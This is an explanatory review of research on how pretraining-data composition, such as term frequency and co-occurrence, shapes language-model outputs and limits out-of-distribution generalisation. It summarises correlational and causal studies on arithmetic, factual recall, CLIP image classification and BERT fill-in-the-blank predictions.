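# How the composition of pretraining data changes what models output, and how far it limits generalisation to new domains

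## What data composition is, and what counts as a causal effect of it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a body of text called the pretraining corpus, which now usually contains trillions of words, mostly from the public web. They then adapt it to answer questions or follow instructions. Data composition means what the corpus contains and in what amounts, such as how much of it is computer code or news, how many documents are about China or Luxembourg, and how often two names appear together. Researchers study data composition because developers can choose it and because most of what a model can do originates in the corpus. Their work addresses whether changing the corpus changes a model's outputs, and whether an uneven corpus prevents a model from handling material unlike what the corpus contains.

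### Pretraining and the corpus

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty. A sentence that occurs 1,000 times in the training text counts 1,000 times toward that average, whether or not it is true or important.

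The amounts depend partly on what people publish and partly on what developers decide. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents these decisions in unusual detail. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language (keeping only English text) removed about 85% of them, and removing duplicates cut the remainder by three quarters. The developers then trained many very small models on different mixtures, used their scores to predict which mixture would work best, and repeated or dropped text accordingly.

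| Source | Tokens available after cleaning | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
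| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Code is therefore counted about three times, while nearly half of the cleaned web text is left out. A shorter phase called midtraining then used 100 billion tokens of selected text, with a lot of mathematics, code and question-and-answer material. Other developers use different mixtures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four open ones, ranging from C4, which is cleaned web text with no code or mathematics, to the first-stage data of SmolLM3, which is 15% code and mathematics combined.

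### Semantic skew

Any mixture of sources covers topics unevenly. Facts in web text roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a small fraction occur very often and most occur rarely. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) lists obscure people and places, specialist knowledge, languages with little text online, and much local history and culture among the rare ones. This unevenness arises because news sites, encyclopedias, shops and forums all repeat the same well-known names, while few people have a reason to repeat a detail such as a village schoolteacher's year of birth. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports a positive association between facts that occur exactly once and models' capacity for discovery, so rarity in a corpus need not be purely a handicap.

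This uneven coverage of meanings is semantic skew. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the corpus of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. France appears 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million, although Brazil has about fifteen times the area. A model that always picks the name it has seen more often will therefore answer "France" when a user asks which of the two is larger. Across all countries and territories, however, this habit often gives the right answer, because mentions and area correlate at 0.62 on logarithmic scales. The small models that Chan and colleagues trained went through an early phase of picking the more frequent name.

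Terms also co-occur unevenly, meaning that some pairs appear in the same document or passage more often than others. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used co-occurrence to estimate how much text supports a given fact. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that contain both Dante and Florence. They ranked facts by document count in five corpora that different groups had collected by different methods, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This suggests that much of the skew comes from what people write about, so a developer who collects more web text will tend to get the same skew.

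### Causal effects and confounding

Statisticians have a precise meaning for the effect of a cause. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets it out using a model he credits to Donald Rubin. Take one unit, such as a pupil, and two possible treatments. Each treatment has a potential outcome, the result that the unit would show under it, and the causal effect is the difference between the two. For a language model the unit is a training run, with its architecture, its random starting values and its procedure. The treatment is the corpus, and Y is any measure of the finished model's behaviour:

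causal effect = Y(corpus A) − Y(corpus B)

The effect is always relative to an alternative. We can't say what the French text in a corpus does until we specify whether nothing, more English text, or more code would replace it. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a property of the data can have a causal effect without being the only cause of a behaviour, and without the behaviour vanishing when the property does. For example, if a controlled change to the corpus lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%, that counts as a causal effect.

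Normally only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend the same year on the old one. With a language model, a researcher who has the corpus, the code and the saved states of the model can run the same training twice and change only the text. The main obstacle is cost. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) take the data mixture as the treatment in this sense, and note that fully retraining a model for every candidate mixture is often infeasible. Researchers therefore use small models, short stretches of training, or comparisons between frequent and rare facts inside one finished model.

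Comparing facts inside one model takes the fewest resources of these approaches and is the easiest to misread. It works only if frequent facts resemble rare facts in everything except frequency, and they may well not. A confounder is something that influences both the data property under study and the model's behaviour, and so distorts the correlation between them. Difficulty is a possible confounder here, because frequent facts may also be easier. A model could guess Florence, a famous city, as the birthplace of an Italian poet without having learned anything about Dante. Accuracy would then rise with frequency even if the additional copies had no effect. Frauen and colleagues describe the same problem in another setting, where a system sends its harder queries to the larger of two models and the larger model can look worse in the logs as a result.

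Kandpal and colleagues raised this objection against their own correlation. They found that human annotators answering the same kind of question were most accurate where the fewest relevant documents existed, the opposite of the models' pattern. This is evidence against the idea that rare questions are harder in general, but it is not decisive, because the annotators had the relevant text in front of them and did not have to recall or guess the answer. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model without the relevant documents, which addresses the objection more directly.

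Researchers can try to remove confounding by calculation, for instance with the back-door formula, or by editing documents and retraining the model. Even retraining can leave some confounding in place. To get a corpus that mentioned every country about equally often, Chan and colleagues had to select different passages, which can change the subject matter along with the counts. They acknowledge that this could mean dropping text on United States politics and adding text on tropical fruit in Madagascar.

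### Four kinds of new input

Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct performance on inputs that differ from the training data in a stated way. Studies in this field describe at least four kinds of difference, and often use the word "generalisation" for performance on all of them.

An unseen item is a new instance of a familiar kind. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models on generated text about invented families and then tested them on names that had never appeared in it. The prompt stated that one person was the father of another, and the model had to complete the matching statement about the son. With enough training examples, accuracy rose from almost nothing to more than 95%. (Zhu and colleagues caution that some of these prompts may yield to shallow matching of names.)

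An unseen combination joins parts that the model handles separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of cases in which a model correctly goes from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but fails when asked to go directly from x to g(f(x)). The gap can be wide. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that every model in its suite gave a single birth year correctly at least 99.1% of the time. When the model had to find the year through an intermediate person, without writing out any steps, most models stayed near random guessing and the best, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%.

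An unseen domain is a whole subject or notation that the corpus barely covers. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses esoteric programming languages as unseen domains and mainstream ones as the familiar baseline. "Unseen" is a matter of degree, since a web corpus probably holds a little text on almost anything.

The term "reversal" covers two rather different tests, both of which reverse an association from training. In the first, a model trained on the fact that Alice's husband is Bob is asked who Bob's wife is. The answer has to follow from the original fact, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two terms does not always give a valid inverse. For example, the fact that every poodle is a dog does not mean that every dog is a poodle. In the second test, the experimenter changes the association itself, so that a pattern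 that gave right answers in training now gives wrong ones.

Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. Zhu and colleagues' models that applied the father-and-son rule to new names did far worse when a question reversed the word order of the training text. The difference almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. As the number of invented families in the training data grew, accuracy on new names rose, but accuracy on unstated but implied facts about people already in the corpus fell from above 95% to below 5%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to a small model's limited capacity for storing names, and deeper models did recover much of the lost accuracy.

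Results also do not always carry over between two tests of the same general sort. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The same saved models scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar test set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The study covers fine-tuning on a single task, so it does not measure the effect of a pretraining corpus, but the gap in scores is a good reason to distrust any claim about generalisation that rests on one test set.

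### Changed outputs and limited transfer

Two claims about data composition are easily confused. The claim about outputs is that composition changes what a model produces, so that Y(corpus A) differs from Y(corpus B) for at least some behaviour. The claim about transfer is that composition limits generalisation, so that a model trained on a more skewed corpus does worse on new input of a stated kind than an otherwise identical model trained on a more even one. Composition that limits transfer must also change outputs, but it can change outputs without limiting transfer.

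Suppose two models differ only in the skew of their training corpora. If they give different answers about Luxembourg, or favour different countries when unsure, but score the same on countries, combinations or subjects that neither corpus contained, that would support the claim that composition changes outputs, but not the claim that it limits transfer. Chan and colleagues come close to showing the effect on outputs. When they evened out the mentions of countries, the early preference for familiar names weakened and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. But models trained on skewed text also learned it once worked examples of the task made up about one token in a thousand. In the main experiments, every country in the test had also appeared in training, so the results concern outputs and the speed of learning much more than transfer.

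Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested both halves, though on artificial sequences. Their models saw a pattern of three tokens, either ABA or ABB, and had to complete a second sequence by the same rule. In the most skewed training sets, each token appeared only in the A role or only in the B role, so a model could succeed by memorising each token's role. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules passed the ordinary test but failed a test that swapped the roles. Models with larger vocabularies passed both tests at every level of skew. Whether the skew limited transfer therefore depended on the variety of the rest of the data.

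A model's failure to transfer also doesn't show that its pretraining data limits generalisation, unless there is a second corpus to compare with. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that scored between 88% and 90% on individual facts. When a question required combining two facts that the model reliably knew, the models failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. The samples were small, with 17 to 25 questions per model, and the models differed in their later training as well as their corpora. Still, a gap that large means that a poor score on new combinations can't simply be attributed to pretraining data. Better evidence comes from changing the data and seeing whether the limit changes. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model of 1 billion parameters. The model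 answered almost no reversed questions after fine-tuning on facts in one direction only, but answered half of them with a different recipe for the fine-tuning data.

Studies of these claims differ in how much control the researcher has over the data. Researchers who test deployed models on unfamiliar material have none, and the models' developers seldom publish the corpus. Correlational studies count what a known corpus contains and compare the counts with the model's outputs. They can use statistical adjustment to try to remove confounders, but only those that researchers have measured. Influence functions estimate by formula how an output would change if one training example had less weight. Researchers gain real control when they retrain a model after editing documents, removing a domain, changing the shares of the sources or keeping only text from before a certain date. Artificial languages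 give the most control, because the experimenter writes the whole corpus and chooses how skewed it is, but they are the least like ordinary text.

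## Correlations between frequency in the corpus and performance

Correlational studies need a corpus that outsiders can search, and they follow much the same procedure. Researchers take the questions in a test and count how often something from each one, such as a number, a pair of names or an object in a photograph, appears in the corpus. They group the questions into bands by count, usually with counts in each band ten times higher than in the last, and plot the average accuracy in each band. Accuracy nearly always rises with frequency, but common and rare items may also differ in other ways.

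### Arithmetic

Multiplication makes a good test because the rule is the same for every number. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, however often each appears in its corpus. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its corpus is the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text. They counted the whole numbers in the Pile, then asked the model to multiply or add a common number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50. The prompt contained up to 16 solved examples. Their measure is the performance gap:

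gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, with a gap of 77.6 points. It got 88.2% of addition problems right, with a gap of 16.8 points. When Razeghi and colleagues ranked the multiplication problems by how often the first number and the answer occur within five words of each other, the gap grew to 89.9 points. Most conversions between units of time also showed large gaps. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, the model got 99.6% of these right and the gap disappeared.

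The gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers can only be large when overall accuracy is well away from both 0% and 100%. Current models make few mistakes in two-digit multiplication, so this test would find only a small gap in them even if frequency still mattered. The correlation may also arise because round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both common in ordinary text and easy to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that confounders may remain.

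### Factual questions

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models answer factual questions more accurately when more pretraining documents mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. They counted these documents by running a program over 2.1 terabytes of text to match names to database entries, which took about three weeks. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents contained both names and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count of either name alone did not predict accuracy. Frequent mentions of Dante therefore seem to help a model name his birthplace only if some of them also mention Florence.

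For the retraining check, Kandpal and colleagues started with a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained on C4. They sampled 100 questions from each tenfold band of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to any of them, and retrained the model from scratch. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, because the original model already got most of them wrong.

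This is much stronger evidence than the curve, but the smaller corpus also meant 30% fewer training steps, which made the second model slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but that does not separate the effect of the deletions from the effect of shorter training. A better comparison would have been with equally common questions whose documents they had left in place. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to account for large losses concentrated on the most frequent facts.

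The check compares many documents with none, so we can't infer from it what would happen if the number of documents containing a fact fell from 1,000 to 100. It shows that composition changes outputs, but it could not have tested transfer, because a model that has never read where Dante was born cannot work it out.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Accuracy on these questions rose steadily with the logarithm of BLOOM's size, and extending that trend gave an estimate of more than 10^18 parameters. This assumes later models would be larger versions of BLOOM, trained in the same way.

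Newer models still show the correlation. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the supporting documents for each question in FineWeb-Edu, the web corpus used to train the small open model nanochat. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five. The corpora of the largest commercial models are secret, so nobody outside the companies can make the same count. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used the page views of Wikipedia articles as a substitute for frequency in the corpus. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured encoding and recall separately, which an ordinary quiz does not do. A model encodes a fact if it can complete the passage that leads up to the fact. It recalls the fact if it can answer plain questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions.

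GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro show where popularity still made a difference:

| | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, of those encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |

When the model could reason before answering, the gap in recall narrowed to 12.5 points. A wrong answer about an obscure fact is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to learn it. The finding has limits, since page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. Developers also tend to prioritise Wikipedia, so even its least popular pages are probably better covered than most obscure material. Still, Calderon and colleagues give a reason to doubt the older interpretation of the curve, that rare facts are missing from the model.

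### Images and the log-linear relation

In the most extensive counting study, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how many pictures of each class image models had seen in training. They examined 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. CLIP models learn from pictures with captions and can then classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the model has not been trained on the test's own examples. The five training corpora included one with 3 million image-caption pairs and one with 400 million. The researchers took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 tests, and counted a pair as showing a concept if the caption named it and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture.

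Accuracy rose in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Here b is the number of points gained each time the frequency grows tenfold. In an invented case, let a be 30 and b be 5. A concept with 100 images then gets 30 + 5 × 2 = 40%. To reach 60%, the logarithm has to rise from 2 to 6, which means a million images. The gain of 20 points requires 10,000 times the data. This is what Udandarao and colleagues mean when they write that linear improvement needs exponentially more data. (The line can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%.)

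Their measured slopes are somewhat steeper than 5. The table gives the average accuracy of one CLIP architecture, ViT-B-16, after training on four of the corpora.

| Training corpus | No images counted | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
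| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

From the second band to the last, accuracy rises by 6 to 10.5 points for each tenfold increase in the number of images. At those rates, raising accuracy by 20 points would take about 80 times as many images on the steepest line and about 1,700 times as many on the flattest.

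The differences between the rows are at least as informative as the slopes. With one to ten counted images of a concept, the model trained on CC-3M is right 12% of the time and the model trained on LAION-400M is right 52% of the time. Both have the same architecture, so most of that difference probably comes from the rest of the corpus. Part of it may be an artefact, because the counting method misses some images and can miss more of them in a larger corpus. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns each concept only from images of that concept.

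The slope compares different concepts, whereas the phrase "needs more data" suggests following one concept as its images increase. Common concepts are more likely to have training images almost identical to the test images, and Udandarao and colleagues tried to rule out this confounder. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a 200-million-pair version of LAION and examined a model trained on the remainder. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in a model trained only on 30 million artificially generated images and captions. These controls make near-copies an unlikely explanation, but they don't address the possibility that rare concepts are harder to recognise.

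That possibility affects their test set of rare concepts, "Let It Wag!", which has 130,000 images of 290 concepts. Half of the concepts have fewer than 100 counted images in LAION-400M. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 object classes. The paper's main text reports drops of up to 20 points, but its full results include a drop of almost 37, from 57.8% to 21.0%. One of the strongest models dropped by less than 12, from 83.4% to 71.9%, and the gap generally narrowed as models improved. However, many of the rare concepts are bird species, dog breeds and aircraft types. People also find it difficult to tell a Cassin's finch from a similar finch, so the drop reflects both the rarity of the concepts and the difficulty of telling similar ones apart.

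### Translation, reasoning and general tests

Facts and objects might depend on frequency more than skills do. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared four tasks using Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. From each task they collected pairs of short phrases with related meanings, one from the input and one from the correct output. In translation, for example, a pair is a phrase and its equivalent in the other language. They estimated from the corpus how likely the second phrase is given the first:

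P(output phrase | input phrase) = documents containing both ÷ occurrences of the input phrase

They then measured the rank correlation between these estimates and the model's probabilities for the same output phrases. They call a high correlation distributional memorisation, because the model's probabilities follow the corpus counts, and a low correlation distributional generalisation.

The correlation between frequency in the corpus and performance was above 0.35 for TriviaQA when measured with three-word phrases. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it was above 0.25 for questions that mainly required knowledge, and it declined as models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Larger models also produced more translations with phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile.

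The match between corpus counts and the model's choice of words weakened in translation, but translations were still better for languages with more phrase pairs in the corpus. Scores on the other tasks also rose with the number of phrase pairs once models had more than about 410 million parameters. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that skill carries over from one language to another, which would be real transfer.

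The mathematics result supports even less, because the Pythia models solved under 5% of the GSM8K problems. The output probabilities of a model that is nearly always wrong can easily be unrelated to phrase counts. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so such errors also count as generalisation. Counts of short phrases may also be a poor measure of memorisation in a task where the same steps apply to different numbers and stories.

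Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used a coarser statistic but trained their own models, which let them keep the training recipe fixed. They compared how often each word occurs in a corpus with how often it occurs in a test:

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of all the words in the test, and P(w) is its share of those in the corpus. The value is lower when the corpus uses the test's words in closer to the same proportions. For models with 3.36 billion parameters, ranking three web corpora by this value alone gave the correct order of accuracy on all eight tests compared. C4, which is reputed to be of lower quality than the two newer corpora, led to higher accuracy than both on tests whose vocabulary it matched better.

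Kim and colleagues then filtered one corpus, DCLM, keeping only the documents that brought its word frequencies closest to those of seven chosen tests. They trained all the models on the same number of tokens. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 points for each one-bit fall in cross-entropy, while accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. This is what one would expect if composition affects outputs without limiting transfer. However, the four other tests were also ordinary English questions and shared about 60% of their word distribution with the seven, so the results are weak evidence about distant domains.

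### Difficulty, counting errors and variety

One way to check whether rare questions are harder in themselves is to give the model the text it needs, so that it doesn't have to recall the answer. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the relevant Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy fell as the number of relevant pretraining documents rose, which suggests that rare questions are if anything easier. *NanoKnow* made a similar check and found that accuracy rose with frequency even when the model had supporting text. This suggests that rare questions are harder, unless the model was adding its own memory to what it read. Neither check measures how easy an answer is to guess without the text.

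The effect of frequency is easier to separate from the effect of question difficulty when the more frequent answer is wrong. Chan and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on such questions by asking which of two things is smaller as well as which is larger. The larger thing is usually mentioned more often, so a model that picks the more frequent name will usually be wrong when asked for the smaller one. At the earliest public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value. The ease of a question cannot explain a preference for the wrong answer. By the end of training, the model had stopped relying on frequency and used other strategies on many of the tasks. In the small models that Chan and colleagues trained themselves, however, accuracy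 stayed higher whenever the right answer was the more frequent name.

Counting errors are large in all of these studies. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents their program had marked as relevant, and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. In the image study, models trained on LAION-400M did about as well on concepts with no counted images as on those with one to ten, so many of the zeros are probably wrong. Udandarao and colleagues left the zeros out of their main plots for this reason. Among the most frequent concepts, they found words such as "watch" and "bear", whose counts combine several meanings. Random errors like these usually flatten a curve, so they are unlikely to have created the correlation, but they make any exact slope unreliable.

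Frequency may also be a proxy for variety. A name that occurs in 10,000 documents usually appears in more kinds of sentence, and beside more other names, than one that occurs in ten. Counting documents doesn't distinguish different documents from copies, but developers usually remove duplicates, as Olmo 3's did. Frequency and variety therefore rise together in a cleaned corpus, and either could explain the correlation with performance. The difference matters in practice because developers can easily repeat a rare document but can't easily find new ones on the same subject. Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes CLIP's success on unfamiliar kinds of image to the diversity of its training data. To separate frequency from variety, researchers need to control the text, as they do when they edit co-occurrences and retrain.

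### Whether a rare item is out of distribution

Even the "rare" numbers in the arithmetic study each occur in the Pile on the order of millions of times, so the study does not measure how well models handle unfamiliar numbers. But if a model has seen two numbers millions of times each and multiplies one much better than the other, it has probably not learned a procedure that works for any number. This failure to generalise within familiar material makes success on unfamiliar material less likely.

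Udandarao and colleagues conclude that the "zero-shot" success of image models largely reflects concepts that were already in the corpus. Their evidence supports this for common concepts. It does not establish how the models would perform on a concept they had never seen, because nobody can be sure that a concept is absent from the corpus. To test this, researchers have to exclude something deliberately, and some have done so by training image-text models without a particular visual style.

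Generalisation is easier to test with combinations than with single concepts, because two common objects may never appear together even in a very large corpus. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) uses test images whose objects each occur in the training data but never in the same example. The frequencies of the individual objects predicted how well CLIP did on these new combinations. This correlation suggests that models transfer more of what they have learned about common objects than about rare ones.

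Accuracy also correlates with how often concepts appear together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used artificial images, each showing a familiar object alongside something else, to test a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. It measured how common each pairing was by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how often two concepts occur together divided by how often they would by chance. Average accuracy at naming the object had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure, with an 18% gap in accuracy between high and low values. Because the measure adjusts for how common each concept is, the frequency of single objects can't fully explain the result. Larger models improved only slightly on unusual pairings. However, the correlation is across different pairings within one model, so it does not show that adding more examples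 of an unusual pairing to the corpus would raise accuracy on it.

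## Causal estimates made without retraining

Because retraining is expensive, some researchers use methods from statistics and economics to estimate causal effects from existing models. These methods rely on assumptions instead of a second training run, so the estimates are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Back-door adjustment

Suppose that the names in famous facts co-occur often in the corpus, and that models also find famous facts easier for other reasons. Fame is then a confounder. A causal graph shows this with arrows, each of which means that one variable directly influences another. Here one arrow runs from fame to co-occurrence and another from fame to the model's answer. The route from co-occurrence back through fame to the answer is called a back-door path, because it starts with an arrow that points into the supposed cause. Comparing only facts that are equally famous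 closes this path. The general formula is:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over every value z

X is the supposed cause, Y is the outcome and Z is the confounder. The term do(X) means setting X to a value, as opposed to finding cases where X already has that value. The formula takes the outcome within each group of cases that share a value of Z, then averages across the groups, weighting each by its size in the whole population.

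In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 1,000 famous facts and 1,000 obscure ones, and checks how often a model gives the answer that co-occurs with the subject.

| | High co-occurrence | Low co-occurrence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous facts | 90% (800 facts) | 80% (200 facts) | 10 points |
| Obscure facts | 40% (200 facts) | 30% (800 facts) | 10 points |
| Raw average | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
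| Adjusted average | 65% | 55% | 10 points |

The raw average for high co-occurrence is (800 × 90% + 200 × 40%) ÷ 1,000 = 80%, and for low co-occurrence it is 40%. Most of this gap exists because 80% of the high co-occurrence facts are famous, compared with 20% of the low co-occurrence facts. Half of all the facts are famous, so the formula gives each row a weight of one half. The averages are then 65% and 55%, so the estimated effect is 10 points.

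Choosing Z is harder than doing the arithmetic. The estimate stays biased if Z leaves out a confounder, and the adjustment can remove part of the real effect if Z includes something that X influences. Each group must also contain both kinds of case. If every famous fact had high co-occurrence, there would be no famous facts with low co-occurrence to compare them with. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requirement gets harder to meet as the groups get narrower.

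### Co-occurrence in BERT and related models

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) applied back-door adjustment to BERT and similar models, which learn by filling in blanked-out words. They gave the models sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___". Each fact has a subject (Paris), a relation (capital of) and an object (France), and a pattern is one way of wording the relation. They tested three explanations of how a model fills the blank.

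| Hypothesis | What the model would be doing | What the formula holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Repeating a sentence from the training text | The pattern, the fact, and how often subject and object co-occur |
| Pattern-object co-occurrence | Giving the object most common with that wording, whatever the subject | Whether the full sentence occurs in the corpus |
| Subject-object co-occurrence | Giving the object most common in sentences with that subject, whatever the relation | How often subject and object co-occur, in five bands |

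Elazar and colleagues drew a causal graph of the whole process, from facts in the world through the corpus and the model to the answer, and revised it until they agreed on it. They then used a standard algorithm to determine which variables to adjust for. They also matched cases, keeping the subject and wording the same. For the web browser Safari, they compared Apple, which shares a sentence with it most often in the corpus (269 times), with Google, which is second (256 times).

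A model could answer that Apple makes Safari either because it has learned the fact or because the two names often appear together, so a test that used only true facts could not separate these explanations. Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which change the relation but call for the same type of answer, such as "Safari was sold to ___". A model that relies on the subject alone will tend to answer "Apple" here too.

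The 32 models tested had all learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books: two sizes of BERT, 25 versions of BERT with different random starting values (the MultiBERTs), four sizes of ALBERT, and a RoBERTa model trained for the study. The effects below are in percentage points. A value of 18.5 means that, after adjustment, the model gives an object 18.5 points more often when it is the object that appears most often with the subject than when it is not.

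| Model | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| MultiBERTs (average of 25) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT (range over four sizes) | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

The averages include relations with very different effects. In the MultiBERTs, the subject-object effect was about 58 points for capitals and for manufacturers, but almost zero for people's occupations. A model that always answered correctly would score only 0.2 on the subject-object test, so knowing the facts can't explain the result. Untrained models with random parameters scored within half a point of zero on the same test. On the pattern-object test, however, their scores were as far as 3.6 points from zero, so the smallest effects on that test could be noise.

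RoBERTa had the same training text as BERT, but its subject-object effect was less than a third as large and its pattern-object effect was larger. The composition of a corpus therefore does not by itself determine how strongly a model relies on co-occurrence. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models may come from an extra training task about how sentences follow one another, which BERT and ALBERT have and RoBERTa lacks.

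The main weakness is that the graph leaves out some confounders. One may be the object's overall frequency. A very common name is more likely to be the one that appears most often with some subject, and a model may also favour common names in general, as Chan and colleagues found with countries. Neither the formula nor the matching controls for the object's frequency, so some of the 18 points may reflect a preference for common names regardless of the subject. The bands are also coarse. Paris shares a sentence with France 31,535 times and with Germany 3,042 times, and both counts fall in the top band.

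Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test whether they have included every confounder. A sensitivity analysis would calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to account for the whole effect, but they leave this to later work. Without it, the evidence that co-occurrence has some effect on these models is fairly good, but the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

### Sensible guesses and failures to generalise

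Elazar and colleagues interpret these effects as a lack of generalisation. A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer however the question is worded, and a different answer when the subject or the relation changes. A model that relies on exact matches will probably fail when someone rephrases the sentence. One that relies on subject-object co-occurrence will tend to give the same answer when asked where a person was born, married or died.

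They also allow that co-occurrence can be a sensible guide. If the training text doesn't include Enrico Fermi's birthplace, a model has to guess, and his Italian name makes Rome a good guess. They reply that the test facts come from a database based on Wikipedia, which was in the training text, so the models had been trained on these facts in some form and did not need to guess.

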